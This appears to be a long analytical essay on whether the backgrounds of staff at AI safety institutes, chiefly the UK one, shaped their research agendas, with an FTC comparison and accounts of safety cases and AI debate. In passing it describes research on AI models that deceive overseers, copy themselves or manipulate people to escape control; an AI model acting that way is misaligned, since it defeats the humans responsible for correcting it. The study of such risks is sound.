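# Did the backgrounds of AI safety institutes' staff shape what the institutes studied?

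## The institutes, the safety community and what the question asks

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies how they could do harm. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and by autumn 2024 five more jurisdictions had similar bodies. Some of the early recruits had spent years working on the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics say these recruits brought their priorities into government, at the expense of work on bias, misinformation and harm to consumers. It is also possible that ministers wanted work on extreme risks from the start and would have got it from almost any competent staff.

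### What an institute does

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together because all of them have a technical focus, a remit for the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. Their core work is testing models. An evaluation is a set of tasks that researchers give a model to find out what it can do, for example whether it can help someone break into a computer network or carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Institutes also do research, award grants, write guidance and standards, advise ministers, and negotiate with companies for access to models before release.

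The main institutes, with their changes of name, are these:

- United Kingdom: the Foundation Model Taskforce (April 2023) became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. "UK AISI" covers the last two.
- United States: the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, November 2023) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST (2025) announced its change into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a presidential order, which Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, reported, had replaced the words "artificial intelligence".
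- Japan: the AI Safety Institute (February 2024).
- European Union: the AI Office (early 2024), which has a safety unit but also regulates the whole European AI market.
- Singapore: the Digital Trust Centre, an existing body that the government designated as its safety institute in May 2024.
- Canada: an institute with C$50 million (2024).
- France: the AI Evaluation Center (2024), part of a national approach that puts innovation ahead of safety.

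The institutes differ greatly in size. The AI Security Institute in London reported in November 2026 that it had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for grants. Its American counterpart started with $10 million and about a dozen people. Japan's institute, as Araujo and colleagues note, announced that it would do no research and development of its own. Staff at an institute that mostly adopts other people's tests have few problems to choose, so any effect of recruits' backgrounds should be easiest to see in Britain.

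### The people and the risks

"Safety community" means people who worked on catastrophic risk from advanced AI in company alignment teams, non-profits or university groups before joining government. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Two of the best-known recruits came from this community. Paul Christiano, who went to US AISI, pioneered training models on human feedback. Geoffrey Irving, who went to UK AISI, helped develop "debate", a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge which is right.

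Part of this community has links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and has become a large source of money and recruits for work on AI risk. In early 2024 VentureBeat traced connections between the movement, AI companies such as Anthropic, and think tanks such as the RAND Corporation. The overlap is partial, and many people work on catastrophic risk without belonging to the movement. Calling someone an effective altruist requires that person's own statement or a sourced report, not just a job at a particular laboratory or think tank.

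For everything else about a person's background, the evidence is the published biography. The AI Security Institute publishes short entries for six leaders. They list a former adviser to the prime minister, a technology investor, an Oxford professor's laboratory post and a former Google DeepMind scientist. The vice-chair, Jade Leung, who led the governance team at OpenAI, comes closest to the definition, but even that entry records a post and no opinions. Two-line biographies leave things out, so a count based on them will probably miss some members of the community. The 2026 leadership is also a poor guide to who made the choices in 2023.

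The risks fall into three groups. Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system. This group includes tests of autonomy, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Misuse is the risk that people use AI to do harm, in cyber attacks, weapons development or fraud. Social harms are bias, discrimination, privacy loss, misinformation, manipulation and harm to consumers.

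Governments had identified misuse and loss of control as dangers in writing by the time the institutes opened. The Bletchley Declaration, which countries signed at the British safety summit in November 2023, attributed the danger of the most capable models to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same passage mentioned disinformation as something such models might amplify, but it did not mention bias.

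Sorting an institute's work into the families takes some judgement. Of the seven research areas that UK AISI gives as examples, alignment, control and autonomy plainly concern loss of control, while cyber misuse and safeguards concern misuse. "Human influence", the study of how AI could sway people's views, counts as a social harm. But the institute's autonomy research also covers models that manipulate humans in order to escape control, so manipulation can count as either a social harm or loss of control, depending on whose purpose it serves. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* promises a focus on "demonstrable risks" and gives a shorter list of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, all of which concern misuse.

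### An institute that never existed

The effect of staffing on an institute's agenda is the difference between what it studied and what it would have studied with different staff. For UK AISI in its first year, the question is whether it would have done less on loss of control and more on social harms if the ministers, budget and founding paper had been the same but the researchers had been statisticians from a consumer regulator, academics who study discrimination in hiring software, and engineers from a standards body.

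Comparing two real institutes measures the combined effect of their staff's backgrounds and their ministers' wishes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one institute recruits from the safety community and gives 50 per cent of its work to loss of control, while another recruits standards engineers and gives it 10 per cent. Suppose also that the first institute's ministers feared loss of control and chose staff who feared it too. If those ministers would have got 35 per cent from standards engineers, then staffing accounts for 15 points of the 40-point gap and the ministers' wishes for the other 25. Nobody can observe the 35 per cent, so separating the two effects depends on finding evidence that narrows down that figure.

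The question holds the ministers' beliefs fixed, but people from the safety community may have persuaded the ministers in the first place. That influence, perhaps a large one, would have come from advisers rather than institute staff, though some people did both jobs. Leung, for example, was the prime minister's AI adviser before becoming vice-chair. The supply of candidates also complicates the question. According to Araujo and colleagues, safety evaluation grew quickly only from late 2022 and early 2023, inside companies and a few non-profits. A government that wanted experienced testers of advanced models in 2023 had few other places to find them. The imaginary institute might have studied different risks partly because its staff could not yet do the tests.

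### How recruits could shape an agenda

Staff backgrounds shape research most directly through research directors. A minister can ask for "safety", but someone has to turn that into projects, and a director who has thought about one problem for a decade will recognize its importance sooner than that of a problem from another field. UK AISI's work on safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting) may be an example, since Irving set out the institute's thinking on them in August 2024.

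Staff also tend to use methods they know. In *Bureaucracy*, a study of American government agencies, the political scientist James Q. Wilson counts staff's earlier experiences and beliefs among the things that shape what agencies do. The policy consultant davekasten, reviewing the book, highlights Wilson's example of workplace safety inspectors, who wrote up clear breaches of minor safety rules and neglected health hazards that mattered more but were harder to measure. Something similar could happen in an AI institute without anyone deciding that bias is unimportant. A researcher who can build a test of autonomous hacking in a month, and has never designed a study of discrimination in welfare decisions, will tend to build the hacking test.

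Hiring can then reinforce the first choices. In a small field, people recommend former colleagues and candidates apply where they recognise the names, so the second round of recruits may resemble the first even if the selection panel is scrupulous. The institute's funding can follow the same connections, since research partners, grant applicants and the reviewers who rank them may all come from circles its staff already know. This can happen without anyone planning it, but dense connections alone don't show that it did. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, told VentureBeat that the think tank's mix of disciplines and experience left little room for pushing an ideological agenda.

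### Lawyers and economists at the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, provides a precedent. Robert Katzmann's book *Regulatory Bureaucracy* (1980) examined how the agency chose its competition cases. Pitofsky reviewed the book in *Agency Structure, Case Selection, and Public Policy* while serving as an FTC commissioner, so he had seen the arguments at first hand. The agency's lawyers leaned towards prosecution, while its economists distrusted cases that protected small firms from more efficient rivals. If the agency had to litigate, the economists preferred cases against the structure of whole industries in which a few firms held most of the market.

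Silverman (1999), in *Breaking Free from the Chains of the Organizational Chart*, describes a predatory pricing case against a large baking company. The lawyers defined the market as wholesale baking alone, which made competition look scarce. The economists included a wide range of substitutes, which weakened the case for a complaint. This comes fairly close to the counterfactual, because people with different training gave different advice to the same agency and commissioners about the same company.

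Katzmann thought careers explained the split between lawyers and economists, since trial experience improved lawyers' job prospects, while economists benefited from a reputation for resisting needless intervention. Pitofsky doubted this, because many economists left for consulting firms that valued litigation experience, but he accepted that the two professions had different leanings.

It is harder to say how far the split changed the agency's work as a whole. In 1960–64 about 89 per cent of its 614 competition cases were charges under the Robinson-Patman Act, a law against certain kinds of price discrimination. In 1975–79 the figure, on a slightly different count, was 6 per cent. Economists gained a much larger say over case selection in between, and Pitofsky credits them with reinforcing the move towards large structural cases. But new leaders had also taken over in the late 1960s, after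 fierce outside criticism, with a mission to change the agency. And of the 170 lawyers in its competition bureau in 1975, only 20 had been there before 1970. These changes happened at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate, and the same problem arises with the AI institutes.

Other research on the FTC emphasises the influence of politicians. Weingast and Moran (1983) found that Congress systematically influenced the agency's decisions. Coate (2002), in *A Test of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied mergers that the FTC evaluated between 1983 and 2000 and concluded that the President set the agenda within limits that Congress would accept. By contrast, Miller and Whitford (2016), in *Professionalism and Credible Commitment*, link a change of outlook at another agency, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, to an influx of economists who were less hostile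 to monopoly.

Wilson's claim was broader than the quarrel between two professions. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) quotes him as writing that, to the extent that an agency can choose at all, "its choices will be importantly shaped by what its executives learned in college". Training can therefore shape only the choices that politicians leave open, but a new institute with a loosely worded remit may have many of them. The FTC also had two professions in separate bureaus, so its commissioners heard both sides. An institute that drew most of its researchers from one circle would lack that built-in opposition.

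### Four explanations

The staffing explanation is that the people an institute hired shaped its agenda, while the mandate explanation is that ministers set the agenda and the institute hired people to fit it.

The security explanation is that the institutes' work was shaped mainly by national security agencies, which wanted to know what AI could do for hackers and weapons builders. CAISI's remit makes this plausible, since NIST lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies among the bodies the centre works with on tests. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that defence officials had been working on AI long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles".

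The division-of-labour explanation is that institutes did not study social harms because other public bodies already covered them. It explains why social harms were missing from the agenda, but not why alignment research was on it.

The four lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Timing | Comparison bodies | When ministers change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | New topics appear after the people who specialise in them arrive | Bodies with similar remits but other recruits study other things | The agenda lasts as long as the staff do |
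| Mandate | Topics appear in speeches and founding papers before the hiring | Ministers with similar aims get similar work from different staff | The agenda moves, even if the staff stay |
| Security | Work grows when security agencies ask for it or lend people | Bodies close to defence and intelligence concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical misuse | Misuse work continues, because the agencies still want it |
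| Division of labour | Another public body was at work on social harms first | Institutes take up social harms where nobody else does | Little moves unless duties pass from one body to another |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same institute. Ministers might ask for work on loss of control, and researchers might take that to mean theoretical alignment research, though it could equally mean emergency planning. The mandate would then explain the subject, and staffing would explain the choice of problems within it. Misuse is the least informative family of research, because each of the first three explanations predicts it. Alignment research is more informative, since a security agency has a less obvious use for it than for a test of hacking skill.

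A change of ministers is the most useful event for separating the influence of staff from that of the government's mandate, because the same researchers work for a while under new politicians. But if the research agenda stays the same, that may only be because the new ministers were busy with other things. If it changes, the reason may be that researchers who disliked the new direction resigned, so the mandate and the staff would again have changed together.

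## British ministers and their advisers in 2023

If ministers set the agenda, we would expect them to mention extreme risks before the government hired specialists in those risks, and in Britain that is roughly what happened. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, discussed "existential threats" with the heads of AI companies in May 2023, when the technology department had a single AI researcher. But he may have got the idea from people advising the government, some of whom belonged to the safety community or shared its worries.

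### From the white paper to the Taskforce's chair

The government's first large statement on AI in 2023 was a white paper on ordinary regulation, "A pro-innovation approach to AI Regulation", dated 29 March (Ropes & Gray, *Is the UK's approach to AI regulation evolving*). Ministers wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors and did not plan a new one (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said that AI was "no longer the stuff of science fiction" and needed rules to make it safe.

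People outside government were giving stronger warnings. Around the time of the white paper, more than 1,000 researchers and technologists called for a six-month pause in AI development. In mid-April Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, published an essay in the Financial Times about "God-like AI", which he feared could "usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), Hogarth wanted companies to spend more on alignment research, collaborate instead of racing, and accept some government oversight.

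Sunak and Donelan announced the Foundation Model Taskforce that same month, with £100 million in funding. The institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists two core parts of the Taskforce's mission besides safety: finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. Both stayed in the department when the Taskforce became the institute in November, so the body's work narrowed towards safety.

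The first sign of that narrowing came before Hogarth had a government job. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a joint statement, published in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they said they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", and that the Taskforce would work on approaches to AI safety.

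Six days later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released its one-sentence warning that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). The published statement therefore could not have put extinction on the agenda of Sunak's meeting. Sunak shared it online and told broadcasters that the government was "looking very carefully" at it.

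Policy had not visibly changed by then. On 31 May, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still described the government as "keenly light touch". Sunak was guarded when asked at a technology conference on 12 June whether he believed in an existential risk. *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* (Hughes, 2023) reported that he began with jobs and misuse, then mentioned risks that "some would call existential", which he found "concerning". He did not say whether he would call them existential himself.

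On 18 June the government named Hogarth as the Taskforce's chair, reporting directly to Sunak and the technology secretary. The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, praised his annual report on the state of AI and his business experience but did not mention the essay. It made safety research a key focus for the months before an international summit that autumn, and gave the chair "delegated authority" on the model of the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines.

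The mandate explanation fits fairly well, because ministers were already talking about existential threats before they picked a chair who had written about them two months earlier. But they also gave him freedom to act on his beliefs.

### Who came in, and from where

In the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth recalled that the department employed only one AI researcher when he started work in June 2023. That researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, Donelan's adviser on AI policy. In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published in September, Hogarth explained that Donelan had recruited Rajkumar, who paused a PhD to join in April. Hogarth said Rajkumar had "materially influenced" much of the government's work on AI safety. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) calls him a leading figure behind the summit.

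The count of one researcher is good evidence that no team of specialists had captured the department before June. It is weaker evidence that specialists had no influence, because that researcher was advising the minister. The count also leaves out everyone who advised Sunak from Downing Street.

Hiring then went quickly. By 7 September Hogarth had announced Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor of machine learning, as research director. He had also announced that David Krueger, who led a Cambridge group working on deep learning and alignment, would help to scope the research programme before the summit. Other recruits had experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organisations: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The second progress report from the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published on 30 October, also listed Jade Leung from OpenAI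 and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating social harms who had led Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics.

Hogarth measured the team by its members' combined years of experience with frontier AI, which rose from 3 in June to 50 in September and 150 at the end of October, so the headcount is hard to work out. The institute had just over 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and more than 100 later. Most people who have worked there therefore joined after the founding paper, but the first group, which included several people from the safety community, joined before it.

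The two reports also name an advisory board of seven and a network of 11 partner organisations. Sorted by where they came from, they look like this:

| Background | Advisory board, September 2023 | Partners, by 30 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety community | Paul Christiano, co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) | ARC Evals, Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research, Apollo Research |
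| Security | Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, deputy national security adviser; Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security | RAND, Trail of Bits (cybersecurity), Gryphon Scientific (biosecurity) |
| Elsewhere | Yoshua Bengio, deep learning researcher; Helen Stokes-Lampard, family doctor; Matt Clifford, technology investor | Advai and Faculty (British AI companies), Collective Intelligence Project, OpenMined |

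Bengio and RAND could both be placed in the first row, with the safety community, instead. Bengio made his name in deep learning, but by 2023 he was a prominent voice on AI risk (though STV News reported that he worried mainly about misuse, such as cyber attacks and disinformation). RAND is an old defence think tank with some newer links to effective altruism. Moving both would give the safety community two of the seven board seats, against three for national security, and five of the 11 partners.

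It was a large minority, and it was concentrated on one subject. ARC Evals had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning the ability to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Apollo Research, which specialised in models that deceive the people overseeing them, worked with the Taskforce on loss of control. Trail of Bits worked on cybersecurity. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project came on secondment to build tests of social effects, and Chowdhury was to develop the work on societal impacts. The Taskforce therefore had specialists in social harms before the institute opened, which counts against any claim that its hiring excluded the subject from the start.

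### The summit and the founding paper

Sunak announced the institute on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement and said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet. He promised that the institute would look at everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. On the same day the government published a paper on frontier risks that drew partly on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

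The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The Taskforce's researchers had prepared short demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* records that the institute opened on the second day, with Hogarth still as chair and the same advisory board.

The founding paper sets out four priorities for the first evaluations:

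- **Dual-use capabilities.** How much a system could help malicious people with cyber crime, biology and chemistry, persuasion, large-scale disinformation or getting hold of weapons.
- **Societal impacts.** Psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation and persuasion, "biased outputs and reasoning", effects on democracy and on trust in institutions, and "systemic discrimination".
- **System safety and security.** How well safeguards stand up to determined attackers, including attackers who exploit badly protected model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and what could make the safeguards stronger.
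- **Loss of control.** Whether a system can deceive its operators, replicate by itself or adapt when people try to intervene. The institute might also track the use of AI to create more powerful AI.

The list names both bias and discrimination and loss of control, but Donelan treated them differently in her foreword. She wrote that some risks were already harming people, while the existence of others was "more contentious and polarising", though she thought those worth taking seriously.

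The general subject of the loss-of-control priority came from ministers, since Sunak had been discussing existential threats since May. The particular abilities it listed seem to reflect the partners' specialities, as ARC Evals tested replication and Apollo studied deception. The Taskforce's researchers or partners may have supplied this part of the text. But there were so few experienced testers in 2023 that a civil servant with no ties to the safety community, asked to write about the subject, would probably have borrowed the same ideas.

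The paper does not say how the budget or staff would be divided among the four priorities, only that early evaluations would "likely" cover them. Its examples of research include ways to check training data for bias and to reduce the filter bubbles that personalised assistants might create, but not alignment. However, the institute reserved the right to take up promising research that others neglected. The paper therefore explains the tests for loss of control much better than it explains the alignment programme that grew up under the research directors hired in 2024.

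The first published test results support the same conclusion. In May 2024, with Sunak and Donelan still in office, the institute reported on cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. These results covered every one of its four priorities except societal impacts. Ministers may have privately wanted that, or the tests for social effects may have taken longer to build. But ministers had officially asked for all four, and recruits' habits and skills could have decided the choice among them.

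### What ministers' representatives told MPs

Clifford had been one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. Six days after it ended, he gave MPs his account of why it took place, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). His main argument was that more investment reliably made models more capable, but even their developers could not predict what new models would be able to do, and almost anyone would be able to use them. He said that training GPT-4 had reportedly cost OpenAI about $60 million, and that he expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times that investment.

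A minister could accept all of this without believing that AI might escape human control, because the threat from terrorists and hackers was reason enough to build a testing team. Clifford mentioned the danger of handing economic and social processes over to AI as a further, "more catastrophic" concern. Still, his definition of safety included alignment, since half of it was about whether a system's actions match what its user intends.

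Greg Clark, the committee's chair, pressed Clifford on whether bias was a safety risk, and Clifford answered, "I think it is a safety risk." He described a summit demonstration in which a chatbot gave less ambitious advice when the prompt contained hints that the user was working class. He also conceded that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk and that governments still disagreed about whether bias and discrimination counted as "safety" issues.

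Emran Mian, a senior official in the department, in effect gave the division-of-labour explanation. He said that existing regulators could deal with harms in their own sectors, and that the Information Commissioner was already taking enforcement action over AI and personal data. "The gap has been on the safety side," he said, so the department had invested there.

Clark doubted that the other side was so well covered. The government had a voluntary standard for public bodies to disclose the algorithms they used, and by his count it had produced six reports in over a year. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported before the summit that ministers had also dismissed eight experts once expected to hold public bodies to account for their use of AI. Mian's account is still useful evidence of what the department believed about the division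 of work, and it does not depend on the institute's researchers. It is less convincing as a description of how well other bodies were doing the job.

### Who persuaded the ministers

All this shows that the political interest came before most of the hiring. It does not show that the interest was home-grown.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to the meeting of May 2023. Sunak recalled Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," he said. Sunak was speaking three years after the meeting, and ACOBA's *Business appointment application* (2025), a letter from the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, concerns a paid post for him as senior adviser to Anthropic. But the joint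 statement from the day of the meeting confirms that they discussed existential threats.

This report's definition of the safety community excludes company heads, but they had close ties to it. Their firms employed alignment teams, and Hassabis, whom Hughes describes as a government adviser on AI, had signed the extinction statement.

The people nearest to Sunak had more conventional careers. Henry de Zoete advised him on AI in 2023 and 2024 and led the creation of the institute and the summit, according to the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*. Before that, he had been a political adviser on education and had co-founded a company that switched households to cheaper energy deals. He became the institute's director in 2026. Clifford had been a start-up investor. Nothing in either man's published career places him in the safety community, although both could have found its arguments persuasive.

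Hogarth's background is harder to classify. His official biography lists no work in an alignment team or a safety non-profit, but he had called for more alignment research and had invested early in Anthropic. He sold that stake after joining the government. A minister's choice of Hogarth also led to a much larger role for Bengio, another sympathetic outsider. Mian told MPs that the department "got to know" Bengio through the board that Hogarth had assembled. The government then chose Bengio to chair an international report on the science of AI risk, for which the countries at Bletchley would nominate experts.

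The safety community may have played a smaller part. Donelan's foreword called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment", and the product itself could have alarmed ministers. My guess is that the government would have wanted some kind of testing body anyway after watching ChatGPT spread, and that outside voices had more influence on how seriously it took loss of control.

### The claims about effective altruism

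Shortly before the summit, The Citizens, a non-profit that investigates technology and democracy, published a briefing on Christiano, Clifford, Bengio and Krueger, who were all connected with the Taskforce. The Citizens argued that the summit was about distant existential risks rather than immediate harms because of the combined influence of large technology companies and effective altruism. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* brought the findings to a wider audience. It also referred readers to a Politico story about the impact of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's AI agenda, though that story is more about advice to the prime minister than about the Taskforce's staff.

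The evidence on Christiano is the most detailed. He had written in support of effective altruism, and he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with the movement, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI. At the time, he worked at OpenAI and lived with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who by 2023 was advising ARC.

For Krueger, The Citizens listed five grants from funders linked to the movement. The grants add up to $2.34 million. It also noted that he had mentored people for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with the same links. Byline Times wrote that he had "personally received" about $2.3 million, but neither publication says what the grants paid for. Taking a funder's money is also weaker evidence of someone's beliefs than his own writing would be.

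The material on the other two is mostly about Google. DeepMind's founders had invested in Clifford's company, and Google had given millions of dollars to Bengio's research institute in Montreal. These could be conflicts of interest, but they have little to do with effective altruism, and it is not obvious why Google's money would lead a government towards alignment research. The briefing also omits the three national security officials on the board.

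Neither publication identifies a decision that came out differently because of these people, or cites a memo, a meeting or a changed draft as evidence of their influence. The dates also count against the strongest version of the claim, because Sunak was discussing existential threats more than three months before the Taskforce announced its board or Krueger's role. Krueger's influence on the research programme is much more believable, since his job was to help scope it.

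The department did not answer Byline Times' questions. Its published position was that normal conflict-of-interest rules applied to all appointments, and Hogarth had agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models. Mian told MPs the following month that the press had "massively oversold" the split between people worried about present harms and those worried about existential ones, and that civil society groups of both kinds had attended the summit. Clifford cited the demonstration on bias. These are fair answers to the charge that the summit ignored social harms, but they do not address who had persuaded Sunak to care about extreme harms.

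### Advice and staff

Advisers' influence on the institute would have left different evidence from that of its staff. Advisers could affect whether Britain had an institute at all and whether its remit included loss of control, while researchers could affect how much work went to each priority and which problems they studied within each one.

The safety community probably had some influence in 2023, mostly indirectly, through company heads who shared its concerns, a public statement that Sunak later quoted, and a Taskforce chair who had argued for alignment research in a newspaper. If the same ministers and advisers had staffed the Taskforce with statisticians and consumer-protection specialists that summer, the founding paper would very likely still have included loss of control, perhaps in vaguer words. The outcome is much less certain if the advisers had been different. The same prime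 minister and technology secretary had published a plan in March that relied on existing regulators, and by November they had an institute with loss of control among its four priorities.

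## Alignment and safety-case research inside the UK institute

The institute's founding paper gave no example of alignment research. Eighteen months later, UK AISI had an alignment team working on a method that the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had helped propose in 2018. A recruit's influence is easier to see here than in most of the institute's work, partly because Irving has written about how he chose what to do there.

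### Two recruits

In the third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced on 5 February that Geoffrey Irving would join as a research director. Irving had led a team on language model alignment at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind. Hogarth recalled that a candidate had told him the previous July that the Taskforce might get some good people, but perhaps never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Hogarth was also recruiting outside alignment, and announced in the same report that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead the work on societal impacts.

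Irving started in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, a post from that October, he wrote that he had left industry because safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI, and because very few senior researchers were doing technical work that could help governments and companies coordinate. He had also been uneasy that safety work inside a company helps speed up AI. In TIME's *Geoffrey Irving*, he said that even companies that want to put safety first "are not in a position where that's easy to do".

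Irving doesn't seem to have arrived with a plan for an alignment programme. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), a post about leaving the institute, he remembered thinking of the move as "setting aside technical safety research" to advise on policy. At the time he believed most of the research he would have wanted to do belonged inside AI companies. He later decided this was "a bad take".

The work Irving did instead goes back to a meeting he had while deciding whether to join. The institute already had people working on evaluations, so he asked what would be left for him. Someone replied, "What do you think?" Irving went to the whiteboard and wrote a long list of topics. By October 2024 he was spending most of his time on safety cases for loss of control. He told the story in a post meant to attract recruits and did not publish the list, but the story is still unusually direct evidence that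 the institute hired a senior researcher without settling what he would research.

Jade Leung had arrived earlier, in autumn 2023, and her background fits the definition of the safety community better than the institute's short biography suggests. Before working at OpenAI, she helped to found and lead the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research group known for its work on threats to human survival, according to GovAI's profile, *Jade Leung*. An older profile on the OECD's AI website, also titled *Jade Leung*, adds that she advised start-ups that "aim to improve the long-term future".

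Leung became UK AISI's chief technology officer in May 2024. She kept that post when she also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her influence on the research is harder to trace than Irving's. GovAI's featured papers include "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks", and the institute went on to do a great deal of this kind of evaluation. But ministers and companies had agreed at Bletchley on government testing, so a different technology chief would probably have overseen much of the same work.

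### The safety-case programme

Safety cases come from defence and other dangerous industries. The developer claims that a system is safe, breaks that claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so that a reviewer can see where the argument is weak.

In August 2024 UK AISI announced that it would sketch safety cases for AI models more advanced than any that then existed, concentrating on loss of control and autonomy. A developer can test a model's abilities to show that it is too weak to escape human control, but once a model is strong enough to escape, the developer needs another reason to believe that it won't. Nobody could write a full safety case for such a model in 2024, so the sketches would have to assume the results of experiments that had not been done.

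The institute's partners included Apollo Research, Redwood Research, two AI companies and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Leung had helped to found. The institute was also talking to researchers in system safety, an older engineering field, but it set out to hire machine-learning scientists first.

Others had suggested safety cases for AI before Irving did. In March 2024, a month before he started work, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) set out a framework for them. David Krueger, one of the paper's four authors, had helped to set up the Taskforce. Under this framework, a developer could argue that a model was unable to cause a catastrophe, that strong enough controls would prevent one, or that the model was trustworthy even though it was able to cause one.

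Irving helped turn the idea into a government programme. "We started the Safety Case Team shortly after I joined," he wrote in *Reflections on AISI*, and at first safety cases took up about 80 per cent of his technical advising. The institute applied the method to misuse as well as loss of control. Its first template, which it published in November 2024, covered how to argue that a model lacks the skills for cyber attacks.

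### Debate

Debate is the part of the programme that owes most to Irving's earlier career. People train AI systems partly by rewarding good answers, which becomes difficult when the answers are too complicated for a person to judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second AI system to help the person judge. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system gets the reward.

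In their example, two systems are asked where to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. The first system then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every detail of the two destinations, because two strong opponents will steer the argument to the point that decides it. This depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and training should push both systems towards it. Irving and colleagues said that experiments would have to determine whether the assumption holds in a given setting.

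They also gave a mathematical reason for hope. Suppose a simple computer program that can make only quick checks replaces the human judge. One debater, Alice, states how many prime numbers are below some enormous number and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. They repeat this with the half Bob picks until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. For a number 100 binary digits long, this takes about 100 rounds, whereas a judge working alone might have to check 2<sup>100</sup> numbers.

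A quick judge can settle the problems in a class called NP, whose solutions are easy to check, if one AI system proposes answers. If AI systems instead debate over many rounds and play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Mathematicians widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy, since real AI systems don't play perfectly and people are not computer programs.

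Their only experiment was a small one in which two players took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier, each trying to make it output a different answer. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four.

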